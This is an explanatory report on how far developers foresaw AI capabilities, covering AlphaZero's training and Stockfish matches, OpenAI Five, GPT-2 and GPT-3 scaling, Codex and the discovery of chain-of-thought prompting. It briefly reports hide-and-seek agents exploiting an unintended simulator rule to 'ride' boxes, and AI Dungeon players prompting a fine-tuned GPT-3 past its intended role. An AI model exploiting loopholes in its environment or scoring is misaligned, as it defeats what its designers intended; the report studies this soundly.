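The order in which AlphaGo Zero learned things also surprised the developers. Human beginners learn about ladders in their first lessons. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones as it zigzags across the board. The AlphaGo Zero paper reported that, "surprisingly", the program understood ladders only much later in training. Silver added that it sometimes played out hopeless ladders across the whole board when it was already sophisticated in other respects.

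Silver recalled in 2020 that the published shogi result came from the algorithm's first run on the game, and that it reached superhuman strength with "no tweaking, no twiddling". *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), which reported the result, mostly supports this account. The researchers used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, except that they scaled the exploration noise to the number of legal moves in each game. They also had to design a way to describe each game's board and moves to the network. They tried a second description of the moves in chess and shogi, which gave almost the same result with slightly slower training, so they ran the program on shogi more than once. Silver could still be right if the published run came first, but nothing in the paper confirms the order.

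The same paper contains good reasons for doubt about chess. The network's design suited Go, where the same local rules apply everywhere, but in chess a pawn's options depend on its row and a queen can cross the board in one move. Chess programs using Monte Carlo tree search had been much weaker than those using the standard method, alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides and skips moves that cannot affect the outcome. Some chess programs had already learned from self-play. Meep, which started from random settings, had beaten international masters in 13 of 15 games, and Giraffe had reached a similar level, but both relied on alpha-beta search and neither came near the best programs. A specialist in 2016 could therefore have expected a self-taught chess program to play well, but had little reason to expect one using the weaker kind of search to beat the champion.

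Silver and colleagues suggested that Monte Carlo search worked because it averages over many positions, so the neural network's occasional large errors tend to cancel out. Alpha-beta search instead passes the largest error up to the move it is considering.

### The chips behind "four hours"

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. Over the full nine-hour chess run, it played 44 million games against itself. A person playing one-hour games day and night would need about 5,000 years to play as many. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs, for a total of 45,000 TPU-hours, or about five years of work for a single chip. Another 64 newer TPUs trained the network.

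So the number of hours reflects how many chips DeepMind had available much more than how easy chess was to learn. The short training time still mattered to the developers, because they could run an experiment overnight and change it the next morning.

The press sometimes confused training a program with running it. Scientific American reported in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero's training involved four TPUs, but that was the number in the single machine on which it played its matches. Generating its training games was a much larger job. According to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*, the program played 4.9 million of them in its first three days.

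The abstract of the 2017 chess paper also claimed that AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in all three games "within 24 hours". The final version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, 2018), gives 13 days for Go. The two figures measure different things and come from different runs.

| Run | Whole run | Overtook | After | Self-play chip time |
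|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, both papers | 9 hours | Stockfish | 4 hours | 5 TPU-years |
| Shogi, both papers | 12 hours | Elmo | about 2 hours | 7 TPU-years |
| Go, 2017 paper | 34 hours | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | 19 TPU-years |
| Go, 2018 paper | 13 days | AlphaGo Lee | 30 hours | 178 TPU-years |

The chip times are calculated assuming that all 5,000 TPUs ran throughout. Elmo was the 2017 computer shogi champion, and AlphaGo Lee is the version that beat Lee Sedol. "Within 24 hours" referred to the time needed to overtake these programs and was correct for the 2017 runs. In the 2018 figures, overtaking AlphaGo Lee took 30 hours, and the phrase does not appear in the later abstract.

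Both Go runs lasted 700,000 training steps, but the later one took about nine times as long. The developers do not explain why in the main text. The later run used 16 chips to train the network instead of 64, which may have slowed training on Go's larger board. It also overtook AlphaGo Lee after 74,000 steps instead of 165,000, so it probably generated many more games for each step. The extra time made little difference to the results. In 2017 AlphaZero won 60 games of 100 against the version of AlphaGo Zero with three days' training, and in 2018 it won 61 per cent against the same opponent with longer thinking times. Neither paper reports a match against the stronger version that trained for forty days.

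### The Stockfish matches

In the 2017 match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Chess programmers objected to the conditions. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, told Chess.com that the result meant little by itself. Both sides had a fixed one minute per move, so Stockfish could not spend more time on critical positions. DeepMind ran it on 64 threads with only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed, which he considered far too little. The version was also about a year old. Other critics pointed out that Stockfish played without its usual library of openings, and that it was unclear whether its processors were a fair match for four TPUs.

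DeepMind met most of these objections in the *Science* paper. It gave each side three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and ran Stockfish on 44 processor cores, as in the computer chess championship. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6. It also won by a large margin against the newest development version of Stockfish and against a version with a strong opening book, and it still beat Stockfish with only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

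The critics were right that the first match had exaggerated the gap. With draws counted as half a point, AlphaZero scored 64 per cent in 2017, equivalent to a lead of 100 Elo points. In the rematch it scored 57.45 per cent, a lead of about 52 points. Silver and colleagues note that the many draws compress such gaps. The longer thinking time probably produced more draws. The question about hardware has no clear answer, because Stockfish cannot run on TPUs and AlphaZero was built for them. The developers therefore let each program use the hardware it was designed for. AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish 60 million.

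### Did chess strength itself jump?

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for sudden jumps in the ratings of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which tested programs against each other on standard machines. Assuming a straight-line trend, it measured each jump in years of ordinary progress and found none of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. The largest, in 2008, was four years, partly because the test machine changed.

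AlphaZero does not appear among that list's leaders. The top programs at the end of 2017 and 2018 were Komodo and Stockfish, and DeepMind never released AlphaZero for others to test. The smooth curve therefore does not show whether AlphaZero was a jump, but the matches allow a rough estimate. The list's leading program gained about 54 points a year on average, so AlphaZero's lead of 52 to 100 points over Stockfish was worth one or two years of progress. A ten-year jump would have required more than 500 points.

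In January 2018, Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten responded to readers' objections to a post he had written on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He had written that chess ratings rose in a straight line for more than 30 years while computing power grew exponentially, and he used this to question whether machines that design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. Some readers objected that AlphaZero, which was missing from his graph, had broken the trend. Others said that a straight line in Elo points really meant exponential growth in quality.

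In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that anyone can turn a straight line into an exponential by changing the scale. He defended the Elo scale as the natural choice because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate and had used it to divide human players into classes of equal width. He put AlphaZero at around 3,500 and the best program on his graph at around 3,400, a lead of two years at the historical rate of 50 points a year.

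Felten added that perfect play sets a ceiling. A player that makes a mistake in one position out of a hundred, in games of fifty moves, errs about once in two games, so at least half of its games are faultless. Against a perfect opponent it would score at least 25 per cent, which puts it no more than about 200 rating points below perfection. Felten cited research by Ken Regan that suggested a ceiling of about 3,600, and told Princeton CITP readers that growth could continue for only a couple of years. The leader of the Swedish list gained 167 points between the end of 2017 and the end of 2020, then only 13 in the next three years. His forecast was about a year too early, though the association's test machine stayed the same for most of this time, which may have contributed to the slowdown.

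Felten's reply is convincing about playing strength. But the objectors may have been thinking of how people built the programs, and the graph shows only how good the best program is. Stockfish came from years of work by programmers and strong players. AlphaZero reached a higher level with no chess knowledge except the rules, which earlier work on chess gave little reason to expect.

### OpenAI Five and hide-and-seek

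OpenAI's work on the video game Dota 2 is a clearer case of developers admitting they had been wrong about a method. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight for about 45 minutes. Each player controlled by OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, made around 20,000 moves per game, compared with about 40 in chess and 150 in Go. OpenAI's team wrote in its June 2018 announcement that reinforcement learning researchers, themselves included, had generally believed games this long would need fundamentally new methods, such as hierarchical learning, in which a system first chooses broad goals and then the steps towards them. The team instead used a standard algorithm at very large scale, on 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores, and the system played the equivalent of 180 years of games a day.

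Long games are difficult because a learning program normally gives less weight to distant rewards. OpenAI multiplied a reward's value by a factor γ for every step of delay. Each step lasted four frames at 30 frames a second, or 0.133 seconds. With γ = 0.998, a reward loses half its value after ln 0.5 / ln 0.998 ≈ 346 steps, or about 46 seconds. During training, the team raised γ to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life to about five minutes. The algorithm could evidently handle this longer horizon, which many had doubted.

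OpenAI Five learned by self-play with more help than AlphaZero had. The developers rewarded it for intermediate achievements such as kills and gold as well as for victory, and restricted the choice of characters. They also had it play a fifth of its games against older versions to stop it from cycling through the same strategies, a precaution Branwen had expected to see in AlphaGo Zero. In June 2018 the system was beating amateur teams. It lost to professionals that August and beat the reigning world champions, OG, in April 2019. The team published its admission with that result. The admission is fairly credible because the team was conceding a mistake, although the same sentence also makes the achievement look larger.

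In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment of September 2019, simulated agents played in teams in a small world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned a reward for staying out of sight and seekers for finding them, but neither side earned one for using the objects. Over several hundred million rounds, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. The seekers then climbed onto boxes and rode them across the floor to the shelters. The researchers wrote that they had not known their simulated world allowed some of these strategies.

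The riding worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it was not standing on the ground. The developers had written that rule, so someone could in principle have found the trick by reading the code, though they would have had to think of looking for it. The agents found it only because their opponents had made every easier strategy fail.

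## Which of GPT-3's abilities did OpenAI expect?

OpenAI expected GPT-3 to be better than GPT-2 at picking up a task from a few examples, and it trained the model to test that idea. It could forecast the model's loss and had reasonable grounds for forecasting scores on some familiar benchmarks. But the papers it published beforehand contain no forecasts of particular skills, such as adding four-digit numbers or writing short programs. The idea behind GPT-3 goes back to a 2017 experiment whose result surprised OpenAI's researchers.

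### The sentiment neuron

In April 2017 Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI described a neural network that they had trained only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. As it read, the network kept a running summary of the text in 4,096 numbers, called units. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell from these units whether a review was positive or negative. They used a penalty that pushes the classifier to ignore inputs it does not need, and noticed that it was using very few units. One unit carried almost all the information about sentiment. That unit alone was enough to classify 92.30 per cent of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for all 4,096 units. When the researchers fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews.

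In OpenAI's announcement *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the team wrote that it was "very surprised" that the network had learned a feature people could interpret, and that predicting characters had led it to the concept of sentiment. Developers rarely admit surprise so directly at the time of a result. But the surprise was narrower than the announcement suggests. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) explain in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* that they chose Amazon reviews because they wanted the network to represent sentiment well, though they did not know whether such low-level training would produce a high-level concept. They had no reason to expect sentiment to appear in a single unit.

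In the announcement, OpenAI also said it believed that the effect was a general property of certain large networks trained to predict the next step in their input. There was still little evidence for this. The same network was poor at judging how closely related in meaning two descriptions of images or videos were. On Yelp reviews of businesses, its accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point when the researchers used ten thousand times as many labelled examples.

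### GPT-2

Radford and Sutskever tested the idea on a much broader range of text in GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) presented their "speculation" that a large enough language model would begin to perform tasks demonstrated in ordinary text, because doing so would help it predict that text. Web pages contain many accidental demonstrations. For example, an article may quote a sentence in French and then give its meaning in English, and a model that can translate will predict the English words better. Learning to predict such passages therefore also teaches the model some translation, although nobody has labelled them as translation exercises.

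The researchers argued that, in principle, a model that predicted all text perfectly would also perform every task demonstrated in it. They did not know how close training could come to this in practice. In preliminary experiments on an artificial version of the problem, large models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit training.

OpenAI collected about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved, and trained models of four sizes on them. The largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, was GPT-2. It scored 55 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. This matched or beat three of four comparison systems, which had trained on more than 127,000 examples that GPT-2 had not. GPT-2 could also translate a little between French and English, although the team had tried to filter out foreign-language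 pages, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text. Other results were weak, and it answered only 4 per cent of questions correctly on Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, called the model's results on tasks it had not been trained on "surprising". It hypothesized that because these tasks were part of predicting language, performance should improve further with more computation and data. This is the clearest record of what OpenAI expected before GPT-3, published fifteen months before the GPT-3 paper, but it does not include how much performance would improve or which tasks would benefit most. It also listed possible misuses of such models and added that there might be others OpenAI could not yet anticipate.

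### What the scaling law could forecast

Kaplan and colleagues replaced part of this general expectation with a number in January 2020. Their formula for the effect of model size on loss is

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (leaving out those that encode the vocabulary) and N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10^13. It applies when the training text is plentiful and training continues until the loss has almost stopped falling. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95.

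The largest model behind this fit had 1.5 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-2. GPT-3 has 175 billion, so applying the formula to it meant extrapolating by a factor of about 117. The constant cancels when we compare the two sizes:

L(175 billion) / L(1.5 billion) = (1.5 / 175)^0.076 ≈ 0.70

The formula therefore predicts a loss about 30 per cent lower for the larger model. With the constant N_c put back in, it gives a loss of about 2.30 for the smaller model and 1.60 for the larger. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. A loss of 2.30 corresponds to a typical p of e^(−2.30), or about 10 per cent, and a loss of 1.60 to about 20 per cent, so the larger model should give the correct token roughly twice the probability. These absolute values are only a guide, because N_c depends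 on how the developers split text into tokens.

OpenAI relied on the scaling-law analysis by Kaplan and colleagues when it designed GPT-3. Following that analysis, Brown and colleagues trained much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. They found that the trend relating loss to training computation continued for another two orders of magnitude with only small deviations. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that the curve must eventually flatten, but it had not yet done so. Later researchers revised the advice on how to divide computation between model size and data, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) discusses the difference.

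The figure of 0.70 does not show which tokens the model will predict better. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a sum, and a larger model goes from almost always missing these answers to always getting them right, so its loss on them falls from 7 to 0. The average loss falls by only 0.000007, so a developer watching a loss of about 1.6 would not notice that the model had learned to add.

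### Few-shot learning as a hypothesis

Brown and colleagues explained in the GPT-3 paper why they expected the model to learn better from examples in its prompt. The largest language models had grown from 100 million parameters to 17 billion in two years, and each increase had improved their writing or their performance on language tasks. Loss fell smoothly as models grew, and lower loss tended to go with better scores on many of these tasks. Because learning from a prompt depends on skills learned in training, they thought it "plausible" that this ability would also improve with size. To test this, they trained GPT-3 and seven smaller models, which had from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Their wording was cautious, perhaps because GPT-2 had performed much worse on most tasks than models trained specifically for them.

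Some outside researchers had reached the opposite conclusion from LAMBADA, a benchmark that tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, using passages where people need the whole text to guess it. Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG held the record at 68.0 per cent, only 1.5 points above a model half its size. They concluded that expanding hardware and data "by orders of magnitude is not the path forward". GPT-3 then scored 76.2 per cent without examples in its prompt and 86.4 per cent with them.

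The critics' figure of 1.5 points per doubling would have predicted much of GPT-3's result without examples. GPT-3 was ten times larger than Turing-NLG, or about 3.4 doublings, which gives 73 per cent. GPT-2's scores also suggested a large gain. Its four sizes scored 46, 55, 60 and 63 per cent, and extending the last step at the same rate gives 84 per cent for 175 billion parameters, or somewhat less if the gains continued to shrink. Neither trend would have predicted the extra ten points that GPT-3 gained from examples in its prompt.

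Experiments on very small models would have been misleading about how examples in the prompt affect accuracy. In the LAMBADA test, the examples showed the model that the answer was always a single word. Adding them lowered the accuracy of the 125-million-parameter model from 42.7 to 22.0 per cent but raised that of the 2.7-billion-parameter model from 67.1 to 78.1 per cent. The larger model's score was well above Turing-NLG's record, though the model was less than a sixth of Turing-NLG's size.

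GPT-3 was therefore new in how well few-shot prompting worked and how many tasks it worked on. Brown and colleagues found that, averaged across 42 benchmarks, accuracy rose faster with model size when the prompt included examples than when it didn't. They also reported failures. On one hard test of whether one sentence follows from another, all the smaller models did no better than chance, and the full model did only modestly better.

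Outside experts found this more surprising. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) described GPT-3's ability to do tasks it had not trained on as "surprising behavior" that had been mostly absent in GPT-2. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a discussion found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and data. But OpenAI had hypothesized this in February 2019. Its researchers had only called it plausible, so they may still have found the result remarkable, but they had hoped for it.

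### Arithmetic and word puzzles

Brown and colleagues wrote ten arithmetic tests of 2,000 problems each and counted only exact answers as correct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the prompt included worked examples.

| Task | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | about half | 100 |
| Two-digit subtraction | about half | 98.9 |
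| Three-digit addition | 8 | 80.2 |
| Three-digit subtraction | under 10 | 94.2 |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | under 10 | 25–26 |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | under 10 | 9–10 |
| Two-digit multiplication | under 10 | 29.2 |
| Two operations on one-digit numbers | under 10 | 21.3 |

Three-digit addition first appeared at 13 billion parameters, and only the full model had much success with four digits. It scored 9 to 10 per cent on five-digit problems, where random guessing would succeed less than once in 100,000 attempts. All-or-nothing scoring gives no credit for getting four digits out of five right, and researchers later disagreed about how far this exaggerates jumps like these.

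The team checked whether the model had memorised the answers. They searched the training text for the test problems in two common formats and found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit addition problems and 2 of the 2,000 subtraction problems. The model also made mistakes typical of calculation, such as failing to carry a one. The search would have missed sums written in other ways, such as in a table, but memorisation is unlikely to explain a score of 80 per cent.

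OpenAI tested GPT-3 on arithmetic, which shows that the team thought the model might be able to do it. But they did not report what score they had expected, and their 13-billion-parameter model would have been a poor guide to the full model's score. The smaller model got 8 per cent of three-digit additions right, and from that someone could reasonably have predicted either 15 or 50 per cent for GPT-3.

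The word puzzles that the team devised show how uneven the new skills were. With examples in its prompt, GPT-3 could remove stray characters inserted between the letters of a word about 67 per cent of the time, and it solved about 40 per cent of the easier anagrams. But it could almost never spell a reversed word forwards, which a child can do. The model's input consists of tokens that average about 0.7 of a word, not individual letters. This explains why all the puzzles were hard, but not why the model could solve some anagrams but almost no reversals.

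### Programs from plain descriptions

The GPT-3 paper reports nine groups of tests, none of which covers programming. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) reported that OpenAI's early investigation of GPT-3 had shown it could write simple Python programs from docstrings, which are short plain-English descriptions of what a piece of code should do. They found this rudimentary ability exciting because OpenAI had not explicitly trained the model to write code. Thirteen of them had also co-written the GPT-3 paper, so they were in a position to know about the early investigation. However, they were writing a year later to introduce a new model, Codex, and did not say when the ability was discovered or what anyone had expected.

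OpenAI collected the code used to train Codex from 54 million public software projects in May 2020, the month the GPT-3 paper appeared. If seeing GPT-3 write programs prompted the project, as the account implies, then the team had discovered this ability by that month, soon after training and probably before any outside user did.

Chen and colleagues measured programming ability with HumanEval, a set of 164 problems that they wrote by hand so that solutions would not already be online. Each problem has a docstring and several automatic tests, and a program counts as correct only if it passes every test. GPT-3 solved none of the problems. This is consistent with the earlier discovery that it could write very simple programs, since the HumanEval problems are harder. The GPT model in their main chart has 12 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the full GPT-3.

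After training on code, a model of that size solved 28.8 per cent of the problems with one attempt each. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from outside OpenAI whose training text was 8 per cent code, solved 11.4 per cent. So the lack of code in GPT-3's training seems to have limited it more than its size did. OpenAI had correctly predicted, from a weak early sign, that a specialised model could excel at programming.

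The Codex team reported two surprises. It had expected that starting from GPT-3's family of models would give better results than starting from random parameters, because those models already understood English. The final results were no better, though training was faster. The team also found it "surprisingly effective" to let the model try many times. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2 per cent of problems. In one of the paper's examples, a single attempt has only a 0.5 per cent chance of success, but 100 independent attempts have about a 39 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer (1 − 0.995^100). A developer who tried that problem once would almost certainly have concluded that the model could not solve it. A user without automatic tests still has to work out which attempt is correct, so 70.2 per cent overstates what Codex could do for most people.

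### Predictable loss and unpredictable skills

Ganguli and colleagues argue that developers keep building larger models, even though they cannot foresee the consequences, because the loss is predictable. A lower loss usually means better average performance across many tasks, so a scaling law makes the investment less risky, but it does not show whether any of the new abilities will be harmful. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear when or why a particular ability appears abruptly.

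Besides GPT-3's arithmetic, "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" gives two examples of sudden improvement. DeepMind's language model Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, scored 60 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. All versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent, and random guessing would score about 25 per cent. These sizes are so far apart that the score may have risen gradually between them. In the other example, the share of correct programs written by a family of Google models rose from 6 to 13 per cent when model size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after hardly changing over the previous hundredfold increase in size. This is better evidence of an abrupt change because the two sizes are close together, though 13 per cent is still a low score.

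These curves do not show what developers at OpenAI, DeepMind or Google had expected, because Ganguli and colleagues cite no forecasts from them, not even from members of their own group who had worked on GPT-3. The closest the paper comes to recording a developer's expectation is a remark about recommendation systems, which was published at the same time as the result.

The developers of the video game AI Dungeon had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found that the right inputs would make it discuss any subject, which gave them access to the whole model through the game. This showed that fine-tuning for one purpose had not removed the model's other abilities, which the game's developers may not have expected. The players had not discovered a new capability, though, because OpenAI already knew that GPT-3 could write about many subjects.

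Ganguli and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict crime, a use they oppose. They gave the models short descriptions of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each person would offend again. Earlier researchers had given the same descriptions to human volunteers. Developers do not normally test language models for this, and Ganguli and colleagues chose it to show how a harmful ability can develop unnoticed as models grow.

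## Why was chain-of-thought prompting found only after GPT-3 was released?

OpenAI tested GPT-3 in the usual way, by asking for the answer at once, and the model failed at most problems that take several steps. Within about two months of the GPT-3 paper, people using the model through a computer game or OpenAI's trial service were getting much better answers by making it work in stages. Research papers on the effect followed between February 2021 and May 2022. Nobody could have found the effect much earlier, because it seems to need a very large model and GPT-3 was the first of that size. But OpenAI could in principle have found it before release, since the finished model already had the ability. Unlike the developers of AlphaGo Zero, who were unsure about a system they had yet to train, OpenAI underestimated a model it had already tested.

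### From a fantasy game to the research papers

In AI Dungeon, the player types what a character does or says and a language model continues the story. In the summer of 2020, paying players could use a version called Dragon, which ran on GPT-3. Players found that GPT-3 got most multiplication problems wrong when asked directly, but could solve them if the player set up a conversation in which a character worked through the problem step by step. Gwern Branwen's *NN Inner Monologue* dates this discovery to July 2020.

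Gwern wrote this account later, but posts from 2020 support it. In one of them, *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, Zachary Robertson described getting GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. He asked the model to explain the method in two steps and corrected its mistakes. He then ran two copies, one to return the next number and the other to keep a running total. He called the idea unoriginal but knew of no earlier implementation. A reader who pasted the same opening into AI Dungeon got a muddled reply. The game seems to have used the older GPT-2 for the first response to a player's own opening, which may explain some of these failures.

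The first research paper to take up the trick, *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021), credits posts by Robertson and a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid with showing that GPT-3 does better at mathematics when a person guides it through the steps. Reynolds and McDonell suggested that a general sentence such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" could often replace the person. In their first example, which asked for f(f(3)) where f(x) = x × x, GPT-3 wrote out its steps but answered 27 instead of 81. They gave examples of the method but no accuracy scores, which may partly explain why researchers usually credit later papers.

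Google researchers then published two papers on the technique. In *Show Your Work* (late 2021), Nye, Andreassen and colleagues had models write intermediate results into what they called a scratchpad. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (January 2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues gave the technique its usual name. The two teams shared one member, Maarten Bosma, so ideas may have passed between them. Neither paper mentions the players in its introduction. Wei and colleagues trace their idea to GPT-3's few-shot prompting and to work from 2017 onward that trained models to write out their reasoning.

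Gwern writes that academic groups "rediscovered" the trick, which may be true of some of them. But Wei and colleagues cite Reynolds and McDonell when discussing how much results vary with the examples in a prompt, so somebody on the team probably knew of a paper that described the players' method. This doesn't show that the team got its idea there. The only visible connection between the scratchpad paper and the players is that the paper came later.

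"Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reasoners" (Kojima et al., May 2022) built explicitly on chain-of-thought prompting and showed that the sentence "Let's think step by step" could replace the worked examples. Reynolds and McDonell had published a very similar sentence fifteen months earlier.

In April 2026, The Atlantic published an article about the players, which Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists as "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning". Researchers were already training models to write out steps in 2017, so "invented" is too strong. The players found that GPT-3 could do it without that training.

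### One problem, with and without steps

Wei and colleagues illustrate the effect with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, which leaves 9. The prompt begins with a solved problem about Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. In ordinary few-shot prompting, the solved problem gives only its answer, 11, and the model wrongly answers 27 for the apples. In chain-of-thought prompting, the solved problem also explains that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is the correct answer.

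GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of neural network that sends its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so it does the same amount of computation for a hard token as for an easy one. If the answer has to come first, the model must work out the whole problem in roughly one pass through the layers. In the second apple answer, it writes about thirty words, numbers and signs before the result, and each gets its own pass. The model can therefore do more computation on a longer problem by writing more steps.

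Nye and colleagues give two further reasons. The model can reread its earlier results in the text, so it doesn't have to hold them all inside the network. It also has to commit to a digit or word at each step, which should stop small errors from building up. To add 29 and 57, for example, their model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and finally 86.

Extra computation alone does not explain why chain-of-thought prompting works. When Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots before answering, one for each character in the equation the problem needed, the models did about as well as when they answered directly. They also did no better when they gave the answer before the reasoning, so the steps probably do more than help the model retrieve relevant facts. Writing only the equation helped with problems of one or two steps but not much with harder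 ones, where the difficulty lies in turning the word problem into an equation.

Gwern's simple calculation shows how the gain can be so large. If a model gets each of n steps right with probability P, and the steps are independent, it gets them all right with probability P^n. With five steps, 90 per cent accuracy per step gives about 59 per cent overall, while 99 per cent gives about 95 per cent. Gwern guesses that getting the same improvement with the ordinary prompt might require a model more than ten times larger.

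Gwern suggests that GPT-3 did not write out reasoning steps unprompted because people seldom show their work in the online text it learned to imitate. This is speculation, but it fits the fact that a single sentence in the prompt can be enough to change the model's behaviour.

### What the papers measured

Nye and colleagues tested scratchpads on evaluating polynomials and predicting the output of short artificial Python programs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

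| Test | Direct answer | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials, examples in the prompt | 8.8 | 20.1 |
| Polynomials, after fine-tuning | 31.8 | 50.7 |
| Programs, examples in the prompt | 11 | 26.5 |
| Programs, after fine-tuning | 20 | 41.5 |

They also fine-tuned models with up to a billion parameters to add numbers of up to eight digits. Even the largest failed without a scratchpad, but models above a certain size succeeded with one and could partly extend the method to nine and ten digits. Scratchpads did not help with programs written by people. With only 374 tasks to train on, the model got 5 per cent right with a scratchpad and 10 per cent without.

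The abstract of "Show Your Work: Scratchpads for Intermediate Computation with Language Models" calls it surprising that "these same models" could do multi-step computations when asked to go step by step. Developers wrote this about their own company's models when they published the result, well over a year after AI Dungeon players had seen much the same thing in GPT-3.

Wei and colleagues ran the larger test, on five families of models. They wrote eight solved problems by hand, including the steps, and put them before every question in four sets of mathematics problems. A fifth, multiple-choice set had its own examples. They compared the results with those from ordinary few-shot prompting. On the hardest set, the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored 17.9 per cent with ordinary prompting and 56.9 per cent when the examples included steps, according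 to *CoT*, a set of online notes on the paper. The second score beat that of a GPT-3 model which OpenAI had fine-tuned on such problems and paired with a second model to check its answers. On problems that need a single operation, including the steps made almost no difference or lowered the score slightly.

The researchers also read 50 solutions in which another Google model, LaMDA, had reached the right answer. The reasoning was sound in 48 of them, and in the other two the model had reached the answer by luck. They then read 50 wrong solutions and found that 23 were nearly right, with a calculation error or one missing step.

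Wei and colleagues found that writing out reasoning steps improved scores only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Jason Wei's later list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, gives the size at which each method began to work: 68 billion parameters for chain-of-thought prompting and 175 billion for the "step by step" sentence without examples. Scratchpads with fine-tuning worked at only 40 million, though on simpler tasks. As with worked examples on LAMBADA, a trial on a small model would have suggested that the method lowered scores.

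*CoT* reports that Kojima and colleagues' one-sentence prompt raised accuracy on one arithmetic benchmark from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. This result isn't comparable with PaLM's 56.9 per cent, because the models and prompts were different.

### How much does elicitation add?

All these methods are forms of elicitation. Their effect can be expressed as how much larger a model would have to be to score as well without them. Reynolds and McDonell's figures for translating French into English allow a rough estimate. They used BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. With OpenAI's instruction and no examples, a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 had scored 22.4. A version half that size scored 23.5 when the prompt contained just the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon, so rewording the prompt helped about as much as doubling the model's size. Reynolds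 and McDonell concluded that OpenAI had significantly underestimated GPT-3's performance without examples, but they tested only the smaller versions, and 64 examples in OpenAI's format still gave the highest score, 38.3.

Extra training can add far more than prompting. In Nye and colleagues' polynomial test, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 examples got 31.8 per cent right without a scratchpad. A model 17 times larger, with a scratchpad but only four examples in its prompt, got 20.1 per cent. Some of the gain from training is probably new skill, so the gain is an upper limit on how much existing skill the training brought out.

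Wei and colleagues note that ordinary prompting often improves little with model size on reasoning tasks, so there may be no larger model that could match a chain-of-thought score using ordinary prompting. A developer who plotted ordinary prompting scores against size could therefore have concluded that bigger models would not help with reasoning, even though the same models were improving quickly with size when given chain-of-thought prompts.

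Sometimes a model seems to lack an ability only because of how its answers are scored. When Nye and colleagues first gave their model examples of running a program, it scored roughly zero because it wrote the final result under the wrong variable name. Once they accepted that name, it scored 26.5 per cent.

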